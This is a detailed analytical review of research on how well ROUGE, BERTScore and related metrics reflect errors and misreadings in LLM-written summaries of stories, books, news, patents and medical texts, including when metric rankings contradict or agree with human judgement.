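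The study also provides little evidence about scores computed against a reference summary. A reference that interprets the story would contain words like "dies" or "attracted", which ROUGE and BERTScore could match. The scores might then register a misread motive better than they did here, if the reference writer understood the story and mentioned the same point.

Finally, the results are for models from 2023. *Can AI Understand Literature?* (Young, 2026), an article for Columbia University, quotes Melanie Subbiah, the study's lead author, as saying in March 2026 that even the best model was "only about 50/50" at giving a reliable analysis of a story. The best model in the study was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, so her remark is not evidence about the models of 2026.

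### Summaries written from memory

The writers' stories were unpublished, so a model had to use the text, but it can summarize a famous book without reading it. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, gave six models (Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini and four smaller open ones) only the title and author of 50 well-known books and asked for detailed plot summaries. Each model wrote five summaries per book. The references were human-written summaries from the study guide SparkNotes.

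ROUGE-1 was around 0.5 and BERTScore was close to 0.9 for all six models, with very little spread. Coronado-Blázquez then had each model grade the summaries from 1 to 10 against the same references. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, but individual grades varied widely. Summaries with nearly identical ROUGE or BERTScore values received very different grades.

The clearest case is *The Man in the High Castle*, Philip K. Dick's novel about a world in which the Axis won the Second World War. A small DeepSeek model summarized it as the story of an amateur scientist who invents a time machine. The novel has no time machine, and Coronado-Blázquez thinks the model drew on the television adaptation. Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge, gave the summary 1 out of 10.

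BERTScore can still be high for such a summary, because a detailed plot summary contains hundreds of tokens, and most words will have a fairly close match among them even if the plots differ. Coronado-Blázquez takes the high scores to mean that the models understand the task and know the books well enough to do it. But without a comparison score for summaries of unrelated books, it's hard to know how much of the 0.9 reflects knowledge of the book.

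For each model, the correlation between the grades and the scores was positive but not significant. The grades are themselves unreliable, which would weaken any correlation. Mistral-7B's grades averaged 8.8, while those from Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini averaged 5.4. However, unreliable grading can't explain the time machine example.

These models wrote their summaries without the text, so their BERTScores can't show that they read anything. Testing whether a score distinguishes reading from recall requires summaries of the same books written with and without the text. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) collected these in *Attention Flows* for 150 novels and nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured overlap with Wikipedia's plot summaries using BLEU, a word-matching metric, and had an LLM match every summary sentence to the chapters it describes.

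| | Full text in the prompt | Title and author only | Wikipedia summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU against Wikipedia (0–100) | 4.2 | 3.6 | – |
| Chapters that no sentence describes | 27% | 42% | 22% |
| Sentences that match no chapter | 5% | 23% | 9% |

Giving models the novel's text raised BLEU by only about half a point, although the difference is larger than its standard error. The choice of model mattered far more, with averages from 1.9 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 6.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with the novel and a better model without it could therefore both score 4.

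The chapter matching shows a much clearer difference. Nearly a quarter of the sentences written from memory matched no chapter, often because a smaller model had made something up. Summaries written from memory were also shorter, which explains some of the skipped chapters but not the unmatched sentences. The matching is imperfect, as the LLM reached an F1 of 80 out of 100 on four novels that people had matched by hand.

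BLEU penalizes paraphrase more than BERTScore does, so this is only indirect evidence about BERTScore. But any score computed from only the summary and a reference has the same basic problem, because neither text shows whether the model had the book in its prompt.

A summary may be judged better even if the model wrote it without reading the book. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics with and without the text, then used the same two models to judge which summary was more complete. The judges usually preferred the summary based on the text, but for some books, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, they often preferred the one written from memory. Because they were judging completeness, a summary could win by including more events, whether or not it described them correctly. For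 famous books, a high score may reflect what a model remembers, even when it was given the text.

Fan fiction often changes a well-known plot, so it is useful for testing whether a model is reading a story or remembering it. In *Llamas Don’t Understand Fiction* (2025), Graciotti, Pannach and colleagues used 59 such stories based on Greek myths, in which annotators had identified 246 deaths. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama 3.3 70B to list who died, who killed them and how.

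At best, 25% of the resulting entries were entirely correct, and some of the false ones came from the models' knowledge of the original myths. When the models worked from their own ordinary summaries, they recovered about a quarter of the victims and a sixth of the ways of dying. Some of this loss happened while extracting the deaths, not while summarising, and a summary may reasonably leave out a minor character's death. But a model that replaces the new death with the one from the myth has failed to use the text, and this error might change only a name and a verb.

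### Newer models and other tests

In *CineSubBench*, Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the subtitles of 1,012 films. Subtitles don't name the speakers or mark the scenes, so the models had to work out who was doing what from the dialogue. Even the better models recovered a film's premise more reliably than a full synopsis, which requires the order of events, their causes and the characters' goals.

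Another LLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference. Its grades were within one point of a second judge's in 98.4% of cases, but one point is a large margin on a five-point scale. The study did not use writers or viewers as judges, and the models may have remembered some of the films.

Nayeem and colleagues did not rely on ROUGE or BERTScore for these tasks, so their results can't show whether the scores do better on newer models. *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) provides more direct evidence, from questions about novels. Every metric based on shared words, including ROUGE-L, correlated poorly with human judgement, even when the comparison used averages for whole systems. LLM judges could agree strongly with people's ranking. The reference answers average about four words, so a correct paraphrase can easily score zero. This is less likely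 with summaries because they are longer, so the result may not carry over to them.

*What Comes Next?* (2026) provides some evidence in BERTScore's favour, though it tested models on continuing stories, not summarising them. Across 32 system configurations, BERTScores ranged only from 8.0 to 9.1 on a scale of 0 to 10, while grades from LLM judges ranged from 3.3 to 9.4. The two nevertheless ranked the configurations similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70, so BERTScores in a narrow range can indicate which system is better. But the comparison was with LLM judges, not human readers, and used averages for whole configurations, so it does not show that BERTScore would identify an individual story in which a model had misunderstood a motive.

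## When do rankings by score contradict rankings by errors?

Researchers use ROUGE and BERTScore more often to compare models than to check individual summaries, and they treat the model with the highest average score as the best summariser. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual scores, so a metric that often misses a faulty summary might still rank models correctly.

Researchers check for contradictions by comparing a ranking of models by score with a ranking by people. The two can differ for reasons unrelated to comprehension, because people may dislike a summary for its style, length or what it leaves out. A contradiction is evidence about comprehension only if people ranked the models by errors and the errors look like misreadings.

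Most of these studies also rank very few systems. Six systems make 15 pairs, so swapping two adjacent systems changes Kendall's tau by 2/15, or 0.13. Tau has to be at least 0.87 or at most -0.87 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With so few systems, the size of the gaps between them and the reasons people give are more informative than the correlation.

### News summaries by GPT-3

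Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems. BRIO was trained on many news articles paired with summaries, and had the best published scores on two standard datasets. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarisation on the same datasets. GPT-3 received only an instruction to summarise the article in one or three sentences.

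For each of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, three participants read the three summaries and chose the best and the worst. The researchers calculated ROUGE and BERTScore on 500 older articles from each collection instead, because those came with reference summaries.

| | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN: best by majority vote | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| CNN: worst by majority vote | 24% | 67% | 9% |
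| CNN: ROUGE-L | 31.4 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| CNN: BERTScore | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.858 |
| BBC: best by majority vote | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| BBC: worst by majority vote | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| BBC: ROUGE-L | 41.0 | 35.8 | 20.6 |
| BBC: BERTScore | 0.901 | 0.896 | 0.869 |

Both metrics ranked BRIO first, T0 second and GPT-3 last for both news sources, CNN and the BBC. People ranked GPT-3 first for both, and for the BBC their ranking was the reverse of the metrics'. Earlier research had suggested that ROUGE differences of five points or more usually match human preferences, but people ranked GPT-3 above BRIO even though its ROUGE-L score was almost seven points lower on CNN and 20 points lower on the BBC.

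The participants chose the summaries they would like to see while browsing the web, and were not asked to look for misreadings. For fewer than 30% of the articles, all three agreed that GPT-3's summary was the best. On CNN, the contradiction seems to be mainly about style and content. For an article about mortgages, BRIO copied sentences with exact rates and dates, while GPT-3 wrote that rates had fallen slightly but were still well above last year's, and that the central bank was expected to raise interest rates further. CNN's own summaries are closer to BRIO's style. The most common complaints about T0 were that its summaries were too short, included irrelevant details and missed key points.

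The BBC result is more relevant to errors, because participants often cited misleading or incorrect information as their reason for rejecting BRIO. People therefore noticed mistakes most in the system with the highest scores.

BRIO's mistakes probably have more to do with its training than with comprehension. The BBC collection, which Maynez and colleagues also used, removes each article's first sentence and uses it as the reference. A model trained on it therefore learns to state things that its source doesn't contain. When BRIO received complete articles, about 30% of its summaries were unusable. Goyal and colleagues replaced these with another of BRIO's candidate summaries or, if none was better, removed the article's first sentence and tried again. They say that removing the sentence often led to factual errors. BRIO may have made these errors by guessing what the missing sentence said,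 without misreading the rest of the article.

### Patents, copying and length

In the news study, the metrics favoured a system that imitated the references. Scores computed against the source can instead favour a system that copies it. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization*, had several models summarise patents, using each patent's abstract and claims as the source. Master's students in computing and engineering rated five of the models on 30 patents, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Of these models, only GPT-3.5 is an LLM in the current sense.

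| Model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Clarity | Accuracy | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 0.523 | 0.738 | 2.60 | 2.88 | 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.431 | 0.670 | 4.55 | 4.35 | 4.45 |
| BART | 0.366 | 0.677 | 3.08 | 2.78 | 2.60 |
| LongT5 | 0.297 | 0.571 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| HUPD-T5-base | 0.233 | 0.605 | 2.18 | 2.02 | 1.70 |

XLNet had the highest ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, but the students rated GPT-3.5 far higher on everything. The summaries were apparently scored against the source text, since the study concerns evaluation without references. The scores support this, because ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L were both 0.523 for XLNet and both 0.366 for BART. The two scores match only if nearly all the shared words appear in the same order in both texts, which happens when a model copies passages from the text it is scored against.

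For a summary copied word for word, precision is 1 and recall is the summary's length as a share of the source's length. If we call that share ρ, then

$$F1 = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}$$

A ROUGE-1 score of 0.523 would correspond to copying about 35% of the source, and 0.233 to copying about 13%. So among models that mainly copy, ROUGE ranks them roughly by how much they copy.

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, reexamined the patent summaries and found that XLNet, BART and HUPD-T5-base often copied long phrases or entire sentences. They say this explains the three models' high ROUGE scores and low clarity ratings. This explanation fits XLNet, but HUPD-T5-base had the lowest ROUGE-1 of the five models in the earlier study, probably because it copied much less text.

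The correlation makes ROUGE look better than it was. Its tau with the accuracy ratings was 0.80, because ROUGE-1 ordered only one pair of models differently from the students' ranking. But that pair was XLNet and GPT-3.5, whose accuracy ratings differed by almost 1.5 points. XLNet and BART, which ROUGE put in the right order, differed by only 0.1. A researcher who used ROUGE to choose a model would have chosen the wrong one. BERTScore had a tau of 0.40 and ranked GPT-3.5 third, just below BART.

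It is unclear how much of this concerns comprehension, because the students rated accuracy by whether a summary contained the same information as the source and may have lowered the rating for omissions. One error looks more like a failure to process the source. A patent defined "RIBS" as "Radio Interface Based Synchronization", and LongT5 wrote about "bribs coordination". BERTScore was of some use here, since LongT5 scored lowest of the five models.

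### From 0.53 to −0.46

*LLM-ReSum* also compared metrics with human ratings from six older collections. BERTScore's tau with accuracy was 0.53 for news summaries, 0.52 for summaries of scientific papers and 0.40 for patents, but −0.46 for government reports. That negative tau would mean that BERTScore usually ranks the less accurate summariser of government reports above the more accurate one.

All four figures seem to be system-level correlations. The government-report and scientific-paper collections each have 12 systems, which form 66 pairs, so swapping one pair changes tau by about 0.03, and the published values are all close to multiples of that. BERTScore's tau was between 0.02 and 0.31 for news summaries in two other collections and for summaries of Reddit posts. These figures seem to be summary-level, because the study marks a tau of 0.04 for the Reddit posts as highly significant,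 which would require about 3,000 data points. The 0.53 and the 0.02 are both for news, but they are different kinds of correlation, so we can learn little about the effect of text type by comparing them.

The patent correlations are even less certain. The paper lists six systems, but its ROUGE and BERTScore correlations with accuracy are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. Five systems would produce steps of 0.20, and only five appear in the earlier table of human ratings. With five systems, only a perfect correlation is significant at the 5% level.

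On government reports, BERTScore correlated negatively with human judgments, ordering 18 of the 66 pairs as people did and 48 the opposite way. The correlation only just passes the 5% threshold, and the study tested 20 conventional scores on the same collection, so about one would pass by chance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that BERTScore works poorly on long documents and give the average report length as 27,631 words. They probably counted characters, since they also give 105 words as the average length of BBC-style summaries that are usually one sentence. The reports would still be over 4,000 words long, which could cause difficulties, but BERTScore did well on scientific papers of about the same length, so length alone can't explain the negative correlation.

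Nearly all the systems in these collections predate ChatGPT. The correlations therefore show that BERTScore can be unreliable for ranking older summarisers, but provide little evidence of how it would rank LLMs on government reports.

### Small score differences and long answers

Researchers may prefer one model over another because of a small difference in ROUGE, or treat the two as equivalent. An informal analysis posted online in 2026 compared BART with DistilBART, a smaller model trained to imitate it, on 1,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles. BART had a slightly higher ROUGE-L (0.240 against 0.232), but DistilBART did better on all six kinds of content the analysis tracked, including dates, sums of money and negation.

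The analysis measured, for example, how closely the presence of a sum of money in the summary depended on whether the article contained one. It did not measure whether the amount was correct, so a summary with the wrong amount could count as much as one with the right amount. The analysis covered only two pre-LLM models and included no human judgments of the summaries. It gives some reason to look beyond a single average, but no evidence about which model misread more articles.

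ROUGE can also distort rankings of other tools. Hallucination detectors try to identify an LLM's wrong answers without seeing the correct ones, for instance by measuring how uncertain the model was. Many researchers test these detectors by using ROUGE to decide which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested six detectors on answers to factual questions by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It first counted an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L against the reference answer was below 0.3, then repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini judging whether the answers were correct.

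The order of the detectors changed with the labels. On Llama's answers, a detector called eRank came first with the ROUGE labels but fourth with the GPT-4o-mini labels, while semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, moved from third to first. Perplexity had the largest drop, on Mistral's answers to one set of questions. Its probability of rating a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

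Answer length is the likely reason. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, whether or not they were correct, because the reference answers were short. ROUGE therefore labelled long answers as hallucinations, and detectors that responded to length appeared to detect hallucinations. One of these, Eigenscore, correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing the content, raised measured performance on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

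The researchers also had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers. ROUGE flagged 95.7% of the wrong answers, but only 40.1% of the answers it flagged were wrong. ROUGE would probably do better on ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included cases where it disagreed with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's labels were also imperfect, since only 73.6% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, describe another way in which correct answers lose points. If the reference answer is only a name, a method that measures similarity to the reference may label a correct answer a hallucination because it adds a true date that the reference doesn't include. They checked ROUGE-L, BERTScore and several other labelling methods against 900 human labels, and found that these methods agreed with people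 much less than two people agreed with each other. Madhyastha (2025), in *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, likewise found that scoring methods designed for a particular task could change the order of models on question answering, instruction following and mathematics.

This doesn't show that ROUGE ranks summarisers wrongly, since reference summaries are longer than reference answers. But the same problem could arise if one model writes much longer summaries than another.

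### Medical reviews with the wrong conclusion

In medical reviews, a single word can make a conclusion wrong, for example about whether a treatment works. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) examines six systems that combined the abstracts of several medical studies into a single conclusion. The references were the conclusions of reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. All six systems were pre-LLM models trained on such reviews.

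Two annotators with undergraduate biomedical training checked whether each system's summaries described the same patients, treatment and outcome as the references, and whether they reported the same direction of effect, for example that the treatment helped or made no difference. Five other raters compared pairs of summaries and chose the one that better reflected the content of the reference. The table gives each system's rank on the same sample of reviews.

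| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Patients, treatment, outcome | Direction of effect | Raters' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| BART | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

ITTC-2 had the highest ROUGE and the most fluent summaries, but did worst on the direction of effect. SciSpace had the highest BERTScore, but came last on the patients, treatment and outcome, and in the raters' choice. Calculated from these ranks, BERTScore's tau is −0.60 with the patients, treatment and outcome, and −0.07 with the direction of effect. ROUGE's tau is −0.47 and −0.20, respectively.

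The annotators and the metrics both compared the summaries with the reference, so a poor reference can't explain their disagreement as easily as it can for news. The annotators agreed well with each other on the direction of effect, with coefficients of 0.85 for the references and 0.78 for the systems' summaries. They agreed much less on the patients (0.33) and the outcome (0.24), so the more negative correlations are based on the less reliable judgements.

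One likely reason is that the systems reused stock phrases. Wang and colleagues found that some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries, far more often than in human-written ones. These phrases can state the conclusion, as in "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". A system that writes this about every treatment will share many words with the references that reach that conclusion and some with the references that don't. The system could get the direction wrong by repeating a phrase from its training, without misreading any of the studies.

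The metrics' own rankings were also unstable. SciSpace came first of the six systems on BERTScore in the annotated sample, but last in the original competition, which scored the systems on the full set of test reviews. Using the competition's BERTScore ranks raises tau with the raters' choice from −0.07 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues attribute the changes in rank to the different sample of reviews. Neither correlation is significant with six systems, so this study can't show that BERTScore ranks medical summarisers backwards. It gives better evidence that BERTScore did not track the direction of effect, because tau for direction of effect is slightly negative with the competition ranks too, at −0.20.

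The correlations across 597 individual summaries support the same conclusion. ROUGE had a correlation of 0.007 with agreement on the direction of effect, and BERTScore had a correlation of 0.036. A later study, *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), also found that automated metrics had limited agreement with people on this kind of summary.

### Handoff notes from the emergency department

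*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of higher scores going with more errors. When an emergency department admits a patient to hospital, a physician writes a note for the team taking over. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small LLM from Meta, to write these notes from the patient's records, and compared them with physicians' notes. Three emergency physicians rated both notes for 50 patients from 1 to 5, where 5 was the best rating or meant no risk to the patient.

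| | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.494 | 0.251 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.876 | 0.827 |
| Correctness (1–5) | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety (1–5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Rate of incorrectness | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Ratings that found a risk from faulty logic | 36 of 150 | 4 of 150 |
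| Ratings that found a risk from hallucination | 5 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

The model's notes scored more than three times as high as the physicians' notes on ROUGE-2, and higher on BERTScore too. But the raters considered the model's notes less correct and less safe, although they judged that none of the model's errors would be life-threatening, even if nobody corrected the notes before use.

The errors may involve comprehension, because the physicians found a risk from faulty logic far more often than a risk from hallucination. But some of the model's conclusions may have been wrong because it lacked information. Llama 2 could take in only 4,096 tokens, so the researchers used rules and another model to choose which sentences from the records to give it.

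The scores favoured the model because it had learned to write like the references. The researchers had spent 200 hours revising physicians' notes into a consistent set of examples, then trained the model on 1,500 of them and used the remaining 100 for testing. The physicians, by contrast, had written their notes during ordinary shifts. Hartman and colleagues add that physicians wrote more concisely, used shortcuts and jargon, and included things they knew that were not in the records. These differences make a note less similar to the reference without making it wrong.

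The three raters had helped to design the system and revise the references, which might have made them favour the model. The study reports no blinding, so they may also have recognised the model's notes and judged them more strictly or more leniently. Their agreement on correctness was good, at 0.76. The comparison shows that a model can have a large lead on both metrics and still make errors at a higher rate, but it covers only one model and the physicians of one hospital, so it doesn't show how often rankings go wrong.

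### What the reference does to a ranking

In the news and handoff studies, the systems with the highest scores had been trained on summaries like the references. Goyal and colleagues provide a rough test of how much this matters. T0 had been trained on summaries from CNN, the Daily Mail and the BBC, but not on those from Newsroom, a fourth collection of news articles. T0 led GPT-3 in ROUGE-L by 3.8 points on CNN, 5.9 on the Daily Mail and 15.2 on the BBC, but trailed it by 0.8 on Newsroom. The articles in the collections also differ, so training may not be the only cause of this reversal.

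An advantage of this kind can hide many errors. ROUGE-1's F1 is 2*m*/(|*S*| + |*R*|), where *m* is the number of matching words and |*S*| and |*R*| are the lengths of the summary and the reference. BBC references average about 23 words, BRIO's summaries 20 and GPT-3's 28. At these lengths, BRIO's ROUGE-1 of 49.7 corresponds to about 11 matching words per summary, and GPT-3's 28.8 to about seven. BRIO would still score higher than GPT-3 if four of the matching words in each of its summaries were replaced with wrong ones, which is enough to change who did something, what they did and where.

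By the same estimate, if GPT-3 had matched 11 words, as BRIO did, its longer summaries would still have reduced its ROUGE-1 to about 42. So length accounts for roughly seven of the 21 points between the two systems, and the choice of words and content accounts for the other 14. The estimate is approximate because the summary lengths come from the 2022 articles and the scores from older ones.

Errors in the reference can also change a ranking. If the reference gives the wrong date, a model that makes the same mistake gets a higher score than one that gives the right date. A shared mistake is unlikely if the model and the reference writer make mistakes independently, but more likely if the model has trained on references with the same faults, as with the BBC summaries. Expert references can contain such errors too, as in the clinical study by Van Veen and colleagues.

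*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found in 2026 that LLM summaries are not generally better than the references used to grade them, although the findings above might suggest otherwise. It compared human references from five collections, including news, science journalism and European legislation, with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it, and ranked the six versions by overall quality.

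People ranked the human reference summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. The references scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, depending on the model, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the references on coherence. With newly commissioned human summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in every collection, which suggests that the existing references were good but not the best that people can write.

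The result is compatible with the news study, where participants preferred GPT-3 to other systems but never saw the reference summaries. It conflicts with the clinical study, where physicians often preferred GPT-4's summaries to the experts'. The two conflicting studies used different documents, writers and raters, and reference quality probably varies as much between collections as model quality does between models. Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers treat added information. In the science journalism collection, journalists had explained things that the scientific papers did not, so the references scored below the models' average when researchers checked them only against the source. Their scores recovered when researchers also checked them against outside knowledge.

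Faithful references remove one cause of wrong rankings, since a model no longer gains points by repeating a reference's mistakes, but style still affects scores. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found that people use a more varied vocabulary than LLMs, compress the source more and depart more from its order. An accurate summary in a model's usual style will lose points for these differences even if the reference has no mistakes.

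But the study also found that the models wrote in similar styles. If two LLMs differ from the reference in the same ways, style will lower both scores by similar amounts and affect their ranking less. The clearest contradictions in this section come from comparing different kinds of writers: models trained on the references with a model that only received an instruction, or a trained model with busy physicians. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* did not test whether ROUGE or BERTScore ranks its five models as people do, so it remains unclear whether rankings of current LLMs are more reliable than these older rankings.

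## When do the scores agree with human judgement?

Overlap scores sometimes agree with human judgement nearly as well as any other automatic method does. Two 2025 studies found this for summaries written by LLMs, one comparing the summaries with their source and the other with summaries by physicians.

### Hotel highlights

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied hotel highlights, very short summaries that an LLM writes to help travellers choose a hotel. They took 120 highlights from an earlier study, in which 30 people judged each one against the hotel's description. The judges could report no error, a hallucination, a contradiction, or both kinds of error. The researchers dropped everyone who had missed a deliberately obvious hallucination, which left 19 to 22 judgements per highlight. The remaining judges often disagreed, so the researchers measured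 how doubtful a highlight was by the share of judges who reported a hallucination.

They then calculated Spearman correlations between this share and a range of automatic scores. In the table, a positive number means that higher scores went with fewer reports of hallucination.

| Method, comparing highlight with description | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Entailment, recent model | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 |
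| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.58 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.58 |
| BLEU | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.41 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.39 |
| Similarity of whole-text vectors (LaBSE) | 0.12 |
| Entailment, older model | 0.08 |

Word overlap here is the share of the highlight's words that also occur in the description. In the correct highlight "Shop in the Mall of the Emirates thanks to the hotel's convenient location", seven of the 13 words occur in the paper's excerpt of the description, counting "hotel's" as "hotel". A false highlight for the same hotel, which is in Dubai, mentions views across the Hudson River. Only three of its 16 words occur in the excerpt: "the", "and" and "from".

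With 120 highlights, the 95% confidence interval for 0.63 runs from about 0.51 to 0.73, so word overlap may be as good as the best entailment model. The F1 scores that most papers report for ROUGE and BERTScore did much worse. When the description is much longer than the summary, ROUGE's F1 depends mostly on how many words match and hardly on how many don't. For a 100-word description, a 12-word highlight that takes every word from it has an F1 of 0.21, while a 20-word highlight with six invented words has an F1 of 0.23. Word overlap gives them 100% and 70%. ROUGE's recall did better than its F1, probably because the researchers entered the highlight as the reference, which makes recall the share of the highlight's words found in the description.

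This measure suits hotel highlights because a description lists facilities and distances, and a faithful highlight has to name one of them, usually with the same noun. An invented pool or view adds words that the description lacks. Overlap of adjectives alone correlated with human judgement at 0.55, nouns alone at 0.41 and verbs alone at only 0.18. Verbs in highlights are mostly words like "enjoy" and "relax", whereas in a story or a meeting, much of what a reader can get wrong is in the verbs.

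In a second test, Schmidtová and colleagues separated three kinds of error. They paid 124 crowd workers to mark the faulty words in 496 highlights, with two workers per highlight. Information was "non-checkable" if the description didn't mention it, such as a claim that a hotel accepts pets. It was "misleading" if it distorted something in the description, such as a claim that a hotel on the roof of a car park has a rooftop terrace. It was "incorrect" if it contradicted the description or contained a severe error, such as placing Amsterdam's airport 15 minutes from a hotel in Istanbul.

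Word overlap correlated with the absence of errors at 0.16 for non-checkable information, 0.09 for misleading information and 0.05 for incorrect information. Poor labels explain much of the drop from 0.63. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample of the marked passages found no error in slightly over half. The best entailment model's correlation fell almost as far, to 0.22 for errors of any kind.

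The differences between the three kinds of error are harder to interpret, because incorrect information was also the rarest, at 7% of highlights. If we adjust for this with the conversion we used for the meeting summaries, a highlight with non-checkable information had less overlap than one without it about 61% of the time, compared with about 56% for misleading and incorrect information. This suggests that word overlap detects additions somewhat better than distortions, but the labels are too noisy to be sure. Any such difference would matter to the business, because incorrect information was the most likely to have serious consequences, such as a guest demanding compensation.

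### Medical records

*Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with 30 patient records of 1,450 to 4,216 words. Six open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.3 70B, each summarised every record for a radiologist about to interpret an abdominal scan, producing 180 summaries. Physicians wrote the reference summaries. Panels of experts graded the models' summaries from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, redundancy, structure and grammar, and noted whether each contained a hallucination.

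The researchers compared these grades with ROUGE, BERTScore and the grades of an LLM judge, Mistral Small 24B. They report Spearman correlations for the metrics, but use a different coefficient, equivalent to Pearson's *r*, to compare BERTScore with the judge.

| Experts' criterion | ROUGE-L (Spearman) | BERTScore (Spearman) | BERTScore (Pearson) | LLM judge (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
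| Completeness | 0.40 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Redundancy | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Structure | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Grammar and terminology | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Hallucinations | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The dashes mark two figures that the paper appears to have copied by mistake from the row for redundancy.

BERTScore agreed with the experts more closely than the judge did on every criterion with usable figures. On relevance and hallucinations, the gap is far too small to be meaningful with 180 summaries, although Vasilev and colleagues call BERTScore's advantage significant. The judge was also a weak baseline, finding only two of the nine hallucinations that experts had identified in one model's summaries.

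The researchers attribute the result to the LLM judge being a general tool and BERTScore a specialised one. The judge draws on everything it has learned, and superficial features of a text can affect its scores. They had also compressed it to run on modest hardware, which makes its calculations less precise, and LLMs tend to lose information in long documents. BERTScore only measures how closely a summary matches what an expert wrote.

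The expert's reference summary is probably the most important part of this explanation. The task was to select what matters for an abdominal scan, and the physician who wrote the reference had already done that. The judge apparently had to work it out from the full record. BERTScore's result therefore depends on a physician having already summarized each record, and a hospital wouldn't have those summaries for new patients.

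BERTScore was weakest on hallucinations, which experts found in roughly 29% of the summaries. At that rate, its correlation of 0.23 means that a summary with a hallucination scored lower than one without in about 64% of comparisons. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that neither the metrics nor the LLM judges can reliably detect factual errors.

### Which conditions matter

The hotel study compared summaries with their source and the medical study used references, so comparison with the source can't be what the two cases share. Comparing with the source also isn't enough for good agreement, because ROUGE and BERTScore computed against short stories had correlations of at most 0.28 with the writers' ratings of faithfulness. A story contains so many words that most of the words in a false sentence will appear somewhere in it, whereas a hotel description contains far fewer.

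In all of these cases, the comparison text leaves little choice about what a correct summary says. A highlight must name something in the description, and the physicians had instructions about which complaints, test results and parts of a patient's history to include. *BALSAM* (2025), a benchmark for Arabic LLMs, provides indirect support. Across its tasks, the correlations of ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore with human judgement varied widely and were low on average. They generally rose when another LLM first extracted a concise answer from each output, which removed wording that the reference would not be expected to contain.

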